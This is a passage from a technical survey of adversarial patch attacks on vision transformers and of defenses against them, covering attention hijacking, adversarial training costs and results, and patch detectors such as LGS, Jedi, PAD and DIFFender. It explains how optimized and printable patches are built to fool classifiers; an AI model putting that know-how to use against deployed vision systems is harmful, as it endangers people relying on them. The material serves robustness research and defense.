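# Defending vision transformers against adversarial patches: adversarial training, patch detection, token smoothing and certified robustness

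## How adversarial patches affect vision transformers, and how defenses are measured

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a vision model give a wrong output. It can be a printed sticker placed in a scene or a square pasted into a digital image, and the attacker does not try to hide it from people. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table with and without a printed sticker beside it. Adding the sticker changed the output of VGG16, an image classifier, from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

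VGG16 is a convolutional network, but much of image recognition has since moved to vision transformers (ViTs), which process images quite differently. Researchers have tried four kinds of defense for ViTs. Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data. Patch detection locates the patch and masks it before classification. Token smoothing alters suspicious tokens (the vectors that represent pieces of the image) inside the network. Certified defenses prove, for individual images, that no patch within stated limits can change the model's answer. Judging these defenses requires some knowledge of what a patch does inside a ViT and what the published accuracy figures measure.

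### From an image to 196 tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by taking the transformer used for language and feeding it pieces of a picture in place of words. In the usual configuration the image measures 224 by 224 pixels and the network cuts it into squares of 16 by 16. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ squares of side $P$, here 14 × 14 = 196. (Researchers call these squares "patches" as well. Below, "patch" always means the attacker's region and "square" the network's.)

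Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned linear map turns into one token. In ViT-Base, a 12-layer model with 86 million parameters, each token is a vector of 768 numbers. The network adds a learned position embedding to every token to record where its square came from. It also places an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any square. After the last layer, a small classifier predicts the label from the class token alone, so an attacker has to change that vector to change the label. A forward pass is one complete run of the network on one image, and it is the usual unit for measuring how much computation inference takes.

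Tokens exchange information through attention. In every layer, learned matrices derive three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The score $Z_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights mix the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(Z_{im})}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

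The layer adds this update to the old token and then processes each token separately. Several attention heads run in parallel, but this does not affect the argument.

In the formula, the weights for each query sum to 1, so the other tokens lose whatever weight one token gains. Each weight is also proportional to the exponential of its token's score, so a modest increase in one score can shift most of the weight. If the class token's query scores all 197 keys equally, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one key's score by 5 increases that token's weight to 43%, and raising it by 10 increases the weight to 99%. The update to the class token then consists almost entirely of that token's value vector, which the attacker also controls if it comes from a square under the patch.

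Each layer of a convolutional network combines each location with its neighbors, so the effect of a local disturbance spreads outward gradually. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a ViT has much less of this built-in locality because its self-attention layers are global. The class token can draw on any square in the image from the first layer on.

### The attack as an optimization problem

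Let $x$ be an image, $p$ the patch, and $M$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch may contain any valid pixel values. This reverses the arrangement in most earlier work on adversarial examples, where the attacker could touch every pixel but move each by only a tiny amount.

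In the simplest case, the attacker has one image with true label $y$ and one fixed position, and looks for the patch $p$ that maximizes the classifier's loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result to valid values and repeats, typically for hundreds or thousands of steps. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack instead maximizes the probability of a particular label.

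A sticker in the physical world has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen. Brown and colleagues therefore optimized an average over training images $x$, positions $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\; \log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t)\big),$$

where $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the image and $\hat y$ is the target label. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, still use essentially this formula to describe attacks on ViTs. Generality has a price in area. Brown and colleagues noted that a universal, targeted patch must be significantly larger than one made for a single image at a single position, and success rates from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable unless one allows for that.

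The number of tokens a patch touches depends on its position as well as its size. In a 224 by 224 pixel image divided into tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, a 32 by 32 patch covers about 2% of the image. It touches 4 tokens if it aligns with the token grid in both directions, 6 if it aligns in only one, and 9 if it aligns in neither. When it touches 9, it completely covers only the middle token, and the other eight keep some of their original pixels. The patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and only 169 of them align with the grid in both directions. A patch placed at random touches 9 tokens about 87% of the time.

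### How a patch captures attention

An attacker could in principle exploit the softmax, but this does not show that trained networks are vulnerable. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, used an artificial attention layer with random inputs to examine when a single token can draw the attention of nearly all the others. They measured how far the token must move before at least 95% of the queries give it a weight of 0.99 or more. This distance shrinks as the query and key matrices get larger, the vectors get longer, and the average input moves away from zero.

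The last condition, that inputs are off-center, matters because it puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, some distance away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving one key toward them raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key toward some queries would move it away from others. Trained ViTs appear to meet the conditions. In the first layer of ViT-Base, the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix, which measures how strongly the matrix can amplify a change, is 60.96 after training, compared with 0.80 at random initialization.

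Ordinary gradient attacks nevertheless make poor use of this weakness. An attention head's output depends on the input through both the values and the attention weights, so by the product rule its gradient has two terms. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the term for the weights is typically about 20 times smaller, because a nearly saturated softmax hardly responds to small changes. The attack therefore proceeds almost as though the weights were constants. Their remedy, Attention-Fool, adds a second term to the attacker's objective. This term is either the average score $Z$ between all queries and the key under the patch, or just the score between that key and the class token's query. Attention-Fool uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids the softmax's small gradients. Patch-Fool, an attack from the same year, uses the weights after the softmax and does less well in their comparison.

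*Corrupting Attention* (2026), a study of object detectors, describes attacks of this kind as specific to global dot-product attention. Deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few sampled locations, required a different attack that used one patch to redirect the sampling and a second to carry the harmful content.

### Are vision transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks?

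Early studies disagreed on whether ViTs were more robust than convolutional networks, and several concluded that they were. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, many of those claims rested on unfair comparisons between a large, heavily pre-trained ViT and a smaller convolutional network.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tried to remove that problem. They paired two sizes of DeiT, a ViT trained without extra data, with two ResNets, the standard convolutional family, and trained the ResNets with the same recipe as DeiT. DeiT-small and ResNet50 are similar in size (22 and 25 million parameters) and in accuracy (79.85% and 78.79%) on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of photographs. They then attacked images that both models in a pair classified correctly, using 10,000 gradient steps per attack and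 patches aligned to the grid. The fooling rate is the share of these images that the model misclassifies after the attack. For comparison, they also applied natural corruptions to squares of the image at the highest severity and averaged the results over 15 corruption types.

| Fooling rate (%) | 1 square attacked | 2 attacked | 4 attacked | 32 squares corrupted | 96 corrupted | all 196 corrupted |
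|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9–100 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 |

The cell for DeiT-tiny under four attacked squares combines two attack success rates, 99.9% with three squares and 100% with four. A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers four aligned squares, although Gu and colleagues attacked separate squares in this test. Attacking one square, half a percent of the image, defeats DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50. However, the ViT does better than the ResNet at every level of natural damage. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which gives little weight to a square of ordinary noise but can give a great deal to one that an attacker has optimized.

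The paper's best evidence for this is Mixer, a network that cuts the image into the same squares but has no attention. Its fooling rate was 31.36%, about the same as ResNet50's. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, also did about as well as the convolutional networks. The gradient measurements are weaker evidence. In DeiT-small, the attacked square accounts for 1.98% of the total gradient of the true label's score with respect to the input, against 0.42% in ResNet50. The difference is clear, but the square's share is still small, and input gradients measure attention only indirectly.

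Alignment with the grid makes a large difference, as Gu and colleagues showed in two experiments. In the first, they moved a finished patch. It fooled DeiT-small on 0.27% of images when shifted by a single pixel, and on 8.43% when shifted by 16 pixels so that it again covered exactly one square. (They call the realigned patch highly effective, which seems overstated.) In the second, they placed a patch of the same size at a random position, generally off the grid, and the fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the ResNet's. So a misaligned patch can work quite well if the attacker prepares it for its position, but a patch made for one position fails when used at another.

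Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small generator network to make patches that work anywhere in an image. During training, Shao pasted the generated patch at a random position in each image and used the fixed victim model's output as the training signal. The patches are universal and targeted. Against ViT-Base, the success rate was 6.7% for a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, 69.6% at 64 by 64 and 97.1% at 80 by 80, which is nearly 13% of the image. The larger ViT-Large was slightly more robust, with a success rate of 88.7% for the biggest patch. Shao also printed patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors, at an angle and bent. The attack still worked in example photographs, but the paper gives no measured success rate for these conditions.

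These patches are far larger than the single square that Gu and colleagues used, but ignoring the grid does not alone explain the difference, since Shao also required one patch to work on all images and produce a chosen wrong label. Swin fared worst in these tests, with an attack success rate of 59.5% at the smallest patch size, although it had done well in 2021. Local windows may well stop one small square from dominating the whole network but offer little protection against a large universal pattern. Neither experiment supports a general ranking of architectures.

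The models in those studies date from 2020 and 2021. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, included a newer one, DINOv3. They fine-tuned four ViT-Base models, each pre-trained differently, to tell images with people from images without. They then attacked the models with a patch method adapted from one designed for convolutional person detectors, with simulated creases to imitate clothing. The success rate is the share of person images in which the model misses the person. It was 40.04% for a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet), 65.17% for DINOv3, 66.40% for a model pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet, and 99.97% for DINO, which was pre-trained without labels.

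The spread is striking, but the tests, which were all digital, limit what can be concluded from it. The patches took up 30 to 60% of the image size, and the images were crops around a single object, so a patch could cover much of the person. Separating that effect from a real attack would require a comparison with patches of random noise, which Cools and colleagues leave to future work. Their success rate also counts people whom the model would have missed without any patch. This matters for DINOv3, whose accuracy on clean images is 81.00% in one of their tables and 94.20% in another. They suggest that more pre-training data makes a model more resilient, which is plausible but still a guess, because the four models differ in several ways at once.

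*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) provides evidence in ViTs' favor. It combined patches with noise and found that ResNet-50 fell from 60.85% under patches alone to 12.49% with added impulse noise, while ViT-Base and Swin-Tiny kept a large part of their patch-only performance. This fits the older finding that ViTs cope well with natural corruption. It does not contradict the result for optimized single squares, because attention tends to discount the kind of noise that was added. The safest reading is that ViTs have a specific weakness to patches built for them, and that their robustness to other disturbances does not predict how well they resist such patches.

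### What the accuracy figures measure

Every claim about a defense depends on a threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker knows and may change. A typical threat model lets the attacker place one square patch, covering at most 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. An adaptive attack also takes the defense into account. If a detector screens the classifier's inputs, for example, the attacker looks for a patch that both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. A patch optimized against the undefended classifier doesn't account for the defense, so it may fail against the defended classifier for reasons that an informed attacker could easily overcome.

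Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly with the defense switched on. It shows what the defense costs when nobody attacks. Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under the particular attacks that the evaluators tried. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly with a proof that no attack within the threat model changes the answer. (Where the limit on the attacker is a distance and not an area, researchers often give a certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the proof holds.) The quantity that a user of the system would most like to know is a different one, the worst-case accuracy: the share of images that remain correct under every permitted attack. Hardly anyone can compute it, but the other two figures enclose it:

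$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}.$$

Suppose a defended ViT classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly without an attack. The attacker may place one 32 by 32 pixel patch anywhere in each photograph. Evaluators run a gradient attack on each one, and the model still classifies 50 correctly, so they report a robust accuracy of 50%. Those 50 may still be vulnerable to other patches, because the attack tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The patch has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, and it can go in 37,249 positions. If a second team uses a better attack and causes errors on 8 more photographs, robust accuracy drops to 42% even though the model has not changed.

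Suppose a certification procedure proves that the same defended model classifies 35 of the photographs correctly under any attack in the threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Another 7 photographs have neither a proof nor a successful attack, so the worst-case accuracy is between 35% and 42%. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested ViT-Base on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a single 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner for every attack. Clean accuracy was 85.0%. It fell to 49.8% under random search, which uses no gradients, to 13.5% under a 250-step gradient attack, and to 0.1% under a gradient attack with momentum and the added attention term. An evaluator who used only random search would have concluded that the model classifies about half of patched images correctly, when a patch covering one of its 196 tokens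 could make it fail on almost all of them.

Certified accuracy can instead understate robustness. A low figure may mean that successful attacks exist, or only that the proof technique is too weak to rule them out. The proof also applies only to the specified threat model. A certificate against one square patch covering 2% of the image does not guarantee robustness against a 3% patch or against two patches at once.

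## Adversarial training against patches

Adversarial training changes only the model's weights, so the architecture stays the same and the finished model runs as before. The developer attacks the model during training, adds the attacked images to the training data with their correct labels, and keeps producing new attacks as the weights change. Most work on this method concerns small perturbations of the whole image. Two groups adapted it to patches in 2019 and 2020, both using convolutional networks. There is less evidence for ViTs, and most of it is indirect.

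### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training places an attacker inside that problem. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, use the objective

$$\min_w \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{M,\,p}\; L\big(f((1-M)\odot x + M\odot p;\, w),\, y\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\,y)\big] \Big\},$$

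where $f$ is the network, $L$ the loss, and $p$ and $M$ the patch and its mask as before. In the inner maximization the attacker now chooses the position as well as the pixels. The second term is the ordinary loss on clean images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the developer has to settle for an approximate attack. One update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 images and leave half of them clean.
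2. In each of the other 50, place a square of random pixels at a random position.
3. Update the pixels of the patch with one step of projected gradient descent.
4. Shift the patch two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, running the network once for each shift. Keep the shift that raises the loss most, or leave the patch in place if none does.
5. Perform steps 3 and 4 a total of 25 times.
6. Update the weights with one ordinary gradient step on the 50 patched and 50 clean images.

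A variant of step 4 that needs less computation tries one random direction each time. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and the patch is 8 by 8, which covers 6.25% of the image. Rao and colleagues kept the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it would not hide the object. This makes their threat model narrower than one that allows a patch anywhere.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) choose the patch's position before optimizing its pixels. They slide a plain gray rectangle over the image, run the network at each position, and keep the position with the highest loss. Then they optimize the pixels there for up to 50 steps. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 70 by 70 square moved 5 pixels at a time has 31 × 31 = 961 positions, each of which requires a forward pass. Their shortcut computes the gradient of the loss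 once for the clean image, adds up the squared gradient under each possible rectangle, and tests only the 30 positions with the largest sums. Both versions assume that a gray rectangle and an optimized pattern do the most harm in the same place, which need not be true.

### Results on convolutional networks

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They tested it with a much stronger attack than the one used in training. They ran 30 attacks of 100 steps and 3 attacks of 1,000 steps on each image, all from different random starts, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 33. The table shows accuracy, calculated from their error rates. The robust figures are for the attack that searches in all four directions.

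| Patches used in training | CIFAR10 clean (%) | CIFAR10 robust (%) | GTSRB clean (%) | GTSRB robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random noise, random position | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimized, fixed position | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Optimized, random position | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimized, search in one direction | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
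| Optimized, search in four directions | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training with patches of random noise gave almost no protection on CIFAR10, so exposing the network to covered regions is not enough. Training at one position also doesn't carry over to others. The GTSRB model whose training patches were all near the top left corner classified 97.0% of signs correctly when attacked there, but 14.4% when attacked at random positions.

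Clean accuracy hardly changed, whereas training on small perturbations usually lowers it. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't affect performance on clean images. Wu and colleagues' face recognition model lost no clean accuracy either, but on US traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the exhaustive position search and to 95.8% with the shortcut.

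Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on how long the attack runs. Against patches at random positions, without a search, the CIFAR10 model trained at random positions kept an accuracy of 83.3% under a 25-step attack, the length used in training, but only 42.8% under a 1,000-step attack. All 33 attempts together lowered it to 39.1%. An adversarially trained model has no separate component to evade, so a white-box gradient attack is already adaptive, and an attacker mainly needs more computation or a better optimizer. The 54.9% in the table may well fall under a longer attack.

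Training on patches made for single images also helped against universal patches. When Rao and colleagues computed universal CIFAR10 patches for one target class, the error rate was 74.8% for the ordinary model and 9.1% for the model trained with the four-direction search.

### Patches unlike those in training

An attacker need not use the patch size that the developer chose for training. Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional face recognition network with rectangles covering about 10% of the image, then tested it on photographs of ten people against a universal, targeted patch covering between 5% and 25%.

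| Accuracy (%) by patch area | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Small-perturbation training | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Patch training, 100 × 50 rectangle | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Patch training, 70 × 70 square | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

Protection extends to patches somewhat larger than those used in training but fails at larger sizes. Only some of the models were highly robust at 20%, although Wu and colleagues use that description for their models in general. With the position shortcut, accuracy at that size was 57.5% for the 100 by 50 rectangle and 92.2% for the 70 by 70 square. At 25%, every variant was below 45%. The figures up to 15% are much higher than Rao's 54.9%, but they were measured with universal patches, while Rao used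 patches made for single images.

Shape seems to matter less than size. Models trained on rectangles also resisted adversarial eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the image, and triangles and a heart that covered 8% of the face. The defense can also work when the number of patches differs from training, at least when the patches are small. In one attack, several small stickers on a stop sign reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 25%, while a model trained with a single 7 by 7 square kept 90.5%. That test used only 40 stop signs, so a single sign changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Like all the other tests, it was digital.

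If larger patches become a realistic threat, the developer has to retrain the model. Learned patch detectors also need retraining when new kinds of patch appear.

### Small perturbations and large ones

Most adversarially trained models are trained only against small perturbations. In the face recognition experiment, this training lowered accuracy against the smallest patch to 48.3%, compared with 80.7% for the undefended model, and helped only when the patch covered 15% or more. Training against patches did not protect the face models from small perturbations either. When Wu and colleagues changed every pixel by at most 4 of its 255 levels, the patch-trained models scored between 0.4% and 3.4%, about the same as the undefended model's 1.7%. The model trained on small perturbations scored 83.8%.

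A linear approximation shows why a model can resist small changes across the whole image but remain vulnerable to a patch. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the true label's score with respect to pixel value $i$. The total sensitivity is $G = \sum_i |g_i|$. An attacker who may change every value by $\epsilon$ can lower the score by at most $\epsilon G$. An attacker who controls one square, which accounts for a share $s$ of the total sensitivity, can lower it by up to $sG$, because each value in the square can change by up to 1. The square can therefore lower the score more when $s$ exceeds $\epsilon$. For a typical bound of 4/255, that threshold is about 1.6%.

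The average share among 196 squares is 0.5%, so the patch attacker needs a square with about three times that share. Training on small perturbations lowers the total $G$ but doesn't limit how unevenly it is spread across the squares. In the gradient measurements by Gu and colleagues, the attacked square's share was above that threshold for DeiT-small and well below it for ResNet50. This comparison is only suggestive, since neither model had adversarial training and no network stays linear over changes as large as those a patch makes.

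Attention probably widens the gap. A small change to a square's pixels moves its attention score only a little, while an unrestricted change can make its token dominate the softmax. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that small perturbations left DeiT-small's attention maps close to those for the clean image, but their own unrestricted attack changed them markedly. Training a ViT only on small perturbations would therefore give it little exposure to the large attention shifts that patches can cause.

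Patch-Fool picks the square whose token receives the most attention in the fifth layer and optimizes all its pixels over 250 steps, both to cause misclassification and to increase the attention the square draws. Fu and colleagues also tested the attack with a cap on the change to each pixel. With a cap of 8/255, DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50, scoring 66.8% against 51.2%. With a cap of 128/255, DeiT-small was less robust, scoring 14.5% against 24.6%.

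They then tested two small models, DeiT-Ti (a ViT with 5 million parameters) and ResNet-18, after Fast Adversarial Training, a low-compute method that makes each training attack in a single gradient step. All the training attacks were small perturbations of the whole image, so the experiment tests whether this training also protects against patches.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Small perturbation, 2/255 | 1 square attacked | 2 squares | 4 squares |
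|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ordinary training | 72.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Ti, trained at 2/255 | 67.4 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| DeiT-Ti, trained at 4/255 | 66.4 | 41.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 71.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, trained at 4/255 | 60.1 | 37.2 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 2.7 |

Adversarial training helped both models. The stronger version, which used perturbations of 4/255, raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy by about 42 points against small perturbations, 18 against one attacked square, and 6 against two. Doubling the training perturbation from 2/255 to 4/255 added less than 3 points against one square and almost nothing against two.

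Fu and colleagues conclude that DeiT-Ti remains more vulnerable than ResNet-18 at equal numbers of attacked squares. The difference is clear with two or more squares. With one square it is one percentage point on 2,500 images, which is within sampling error, and ResNet-18 had also lost twice as much clean accuracy. Some robustness does transfer here, unlike in the face recognition test with the smallest patch, but far too little to serve as a defense. The experiment did not test DeiT-Ti after training on Patch-Fool's own patches.

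### What training costs

Each inner step of the attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary update. An update with $k$ inner steps on every image therefore takes roughly $k+1$ times as much computation as usual. Rao and colleagues attacked only half of each batch, so their updates with 25 steps took roughly $1 + 25/2 = 13.5$ times as much.

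The position search adds further compute. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, an inner step takes as much as 3 forward passes without a search and 7 with the four-direction search, which raises the factor from 13.5 to about 30. For Wu's method, with 50 inner steps on every image, the factor would be about 370 with the exhaustive search over 961 positions and 62 with the shortcut. This was feasible because training ran for only 5 epochs (passes through the data) on about 3,200 photographs.

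The search is not always worth the computation it takes. Rao and colleagues repeated their training with a limit of 50 forward passes per attack, which allowed 50 steps at a random position or 10 steps with the four-direction search. On CIFAR10, robust accuracy was 64.3% with random positions and 43.5% with the search. The 64.3% is also higher than the 54.9% in the earlier table, where the search used 125 forward passes. On GTSRB, the search in one direction did best, with 89.6% against 80.0% for random positions. For CIFAR10 at least, it seems better to use extra computation to optimize the patch's pixels than its position.

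That may be even more true of ViTs. Gu and colleagues found that an attack on DeiT-tiny worked about equally well at every square, whereas attacks on ResNet18 worked best near the center. The token grid would also interfere with Rao's search, which shifts the patch by two pixels and compares losses. A finished patch loses nearly all its effect on DeiT-small when it moves by one pixel, so the search would probably reject most moves. Drawing positions at random, some aligned with the grid and some not, would take less computation, although nobody in these studies tried it on a ViT. However, Rao's models were vulnerable at far fewer positions after patch training, and random placement may miss the ones that remain.

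Large ViTs are expensive to train even without an attacker. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) traces much of the extra time to the large number of input tokens and drops some of them during training, with attention as the guide, because dropping them naively reduces robustness. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) puts the cost of comparing training settings for XCiT-S, a small transformer, at 2,632 hours on a TPUv3, one of Google's AI chips, if done on all of ImageNet. (It equates this with 179 days, but 2,632 hours is about 110.)

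For a very large model, the best guide is the training schedule that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used for ViT-g, which has about a billion parameters. They trained on 5.12 billion samples, equivalent to 4,000 passes through ImageNet, with two or three attack steps for each sample, which required at least 15 billion forward and backward passes through the model. To keep the computation manageable, they shrank most images to 84 by 84 pixels, which gives this model 36 tokens instead of 256, and used full-size images only at the end. They report a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0% against small perturbations. Accuracy was 46.7% against an attack that limits only the sum of all changes, and so can concentrate them in a few pixels. None of the attacks in training or in these tests was a patch. The two robust figures aren't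 strictly comparable because the attacks have different kinds of limits, but the drop is in the expected direction.

Adversarial training also gains less from extra computation than ordinary training does, according to the scaling laws that Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues derived for small perturbations in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). *RobustART* (2021) reports that ViT-B/16 did not converge when trained with the heavy data augmentation that ViTs usually need on batches made up entirely of attacked images. Mixing in clean images solved the problem, which is an argument for keeping the clean half of Rao's batches.

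Recent work on adversarial training for ViTs aims to reduce compute or improve stability, and does not focus on patches. Gopal (2025), in *SAFER*, fine-tunes only the layers most prone to overfitting and reports typical gains of around 5%. *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large ViTs, and that methods which need less compute because they adjust only a small set of added weights still don't match full fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) proposes two-stage training and describes research on ViT robustness as still limited. A developer who wants a ViT trained against patches today therefore has to transfer a recipe from small convolutional networks and fund the experiment.

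The extra computation is needed only once, during training. The trained model classifies an image in one forward pass, like an undefended one. For 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, patch training at Rao's factor of 13.5 adds the equivalent of about 4.8 billion forward passes. A defense that adds one forward pass to every classification adds as much computation after 4.8 billion images, and one that adds a hundred passes does so after 48 million. For a busy service or a camera with little computing power, adversarial training may well be the more efficient choice, provided that the patches used in attacks resemble those in the training data.

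## Patch detectors that find and mask the attacked region

A patch detector locates a suspicious region of the image, covers or repaints it, and passes the result to the classifier. The trained model stays unchanged, so a developer can add a detector to a system already in use. Many patch detectors need no attacked images for training, so they avoid the main weakness of adversarial training, which is its dependence on patches like those in the training data. They rely instead on a cue, a measurable property that is common in patches and rare in ordinary scenes, and an attacker who knows the cue will try to make a patch without it.

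### From suspicion scores to a repaired image

The detector first gives every pixel or small window of the attacked image $x'$ a suspicion score $s(x')$. It then builds a mask and fills it:

$$\hat M = \mathbf{1}[\,s(x') > \tau\,], \qquad \hat x = (1-\hat M)\odot x' + \hat M\odot r .$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold, $\hat M$ is the estimated mask, and $r$ is the filling, often plain black. The classifier receives only $\hat x$, so a mask that covers the whole patch keeps out all of the attacker's pixels. If the mask also covers the object, the classifier cannot recognize it.

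The simplest cue is roughness. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), which Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed in 2019, exploits the sharp changes between neighboring pixels that are typical of optimized patches. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, give its central step as

$$\hat x = x' \odot (1-\lambda\, g(x')),$$

where $g$ is the normalized local change in pixel values and $\lambda$ sets the strength. LGS therefore has no separate filling step, because it darkens each pixel in proportion to the roughness around it. Digital watermarking, a 2018 defense by Hayes, uses a different gradient, that of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. It masks areas where large values cluster.

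Jedi (2023) locates patches using entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in a window that have value $i$. A window of clear sky contains few distinct values and has an entropy near 0 bits. A window in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8 bits. Optimized patches tend to have high entropy, but so do foliage and gravel. Jedi also requires a rough prior estimate of how entropy is distributed in clean images and in patches. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, completes the shape of the suspected patch before Jedi repaints the region.

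*Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021) replaces the hand-made cue with a neural network trained to outline patches, then completes the outline in a second step. This makes detection depend on training data again. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested SAC, counting a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it. SAC found all the noise-like patches, which resemble its training data, but fewer than 2% of the patches in five of six natural-looking designs.

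PAD itself requires no training and combines two cues. One is the mutual information between a window $A$ and each of its four neighbors $B$,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which measures how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in the other. The other cue is compression. PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each area changes, since a pasted patch usually has a different compression history from the photograph around it. It averages the two score maps, keeps the highest 20% of values and removes scattered specks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose segmentation model, then outlines every region in the image, and PAD blacks out each region that has more than half its area inside the remaining map. On the six natural-looking designs, PAD found between 31% and 81% of the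 patches.

The mutual-information cue may not work for the reason given. Jing and colleagues argue that a patch has little to do with its surroundings and so should share little information with them. But their score is the mutual information itself, and their algorithm keeps the highest values. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) also reports abnormally high mutual information in patches. A likely explanation is that small windows inflate the estimate. A window of 50 by 50 pixels provides only 2,500 pairs of values out of 65,536 possible pairs, so in busy texture most pairs occur only once and unrelated windows appear to share information. If so, the score is high where texture is busy, which makes it similar to the entropy that Jedi uses.

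Two other methods use generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like. NutNet (2024) reconstructs the image and treats regions with a large reconstruction error as suspicious. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Kang and colleagues first tried to clean whole images this way but found no noise level that worked, because a little noise left the patch in place and a lot destroyed the scene. At an intermediate level, however, denoised versions of the same image differed most inside the patch.

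DIFFender turns this disagreement into a mask:

1. Add noise to the image at half the maximum ratio.
2. Denoise it in a single step twice, once guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once without text.
3. Subtract one result from the other, average over three repetitions, and apply a threshold.
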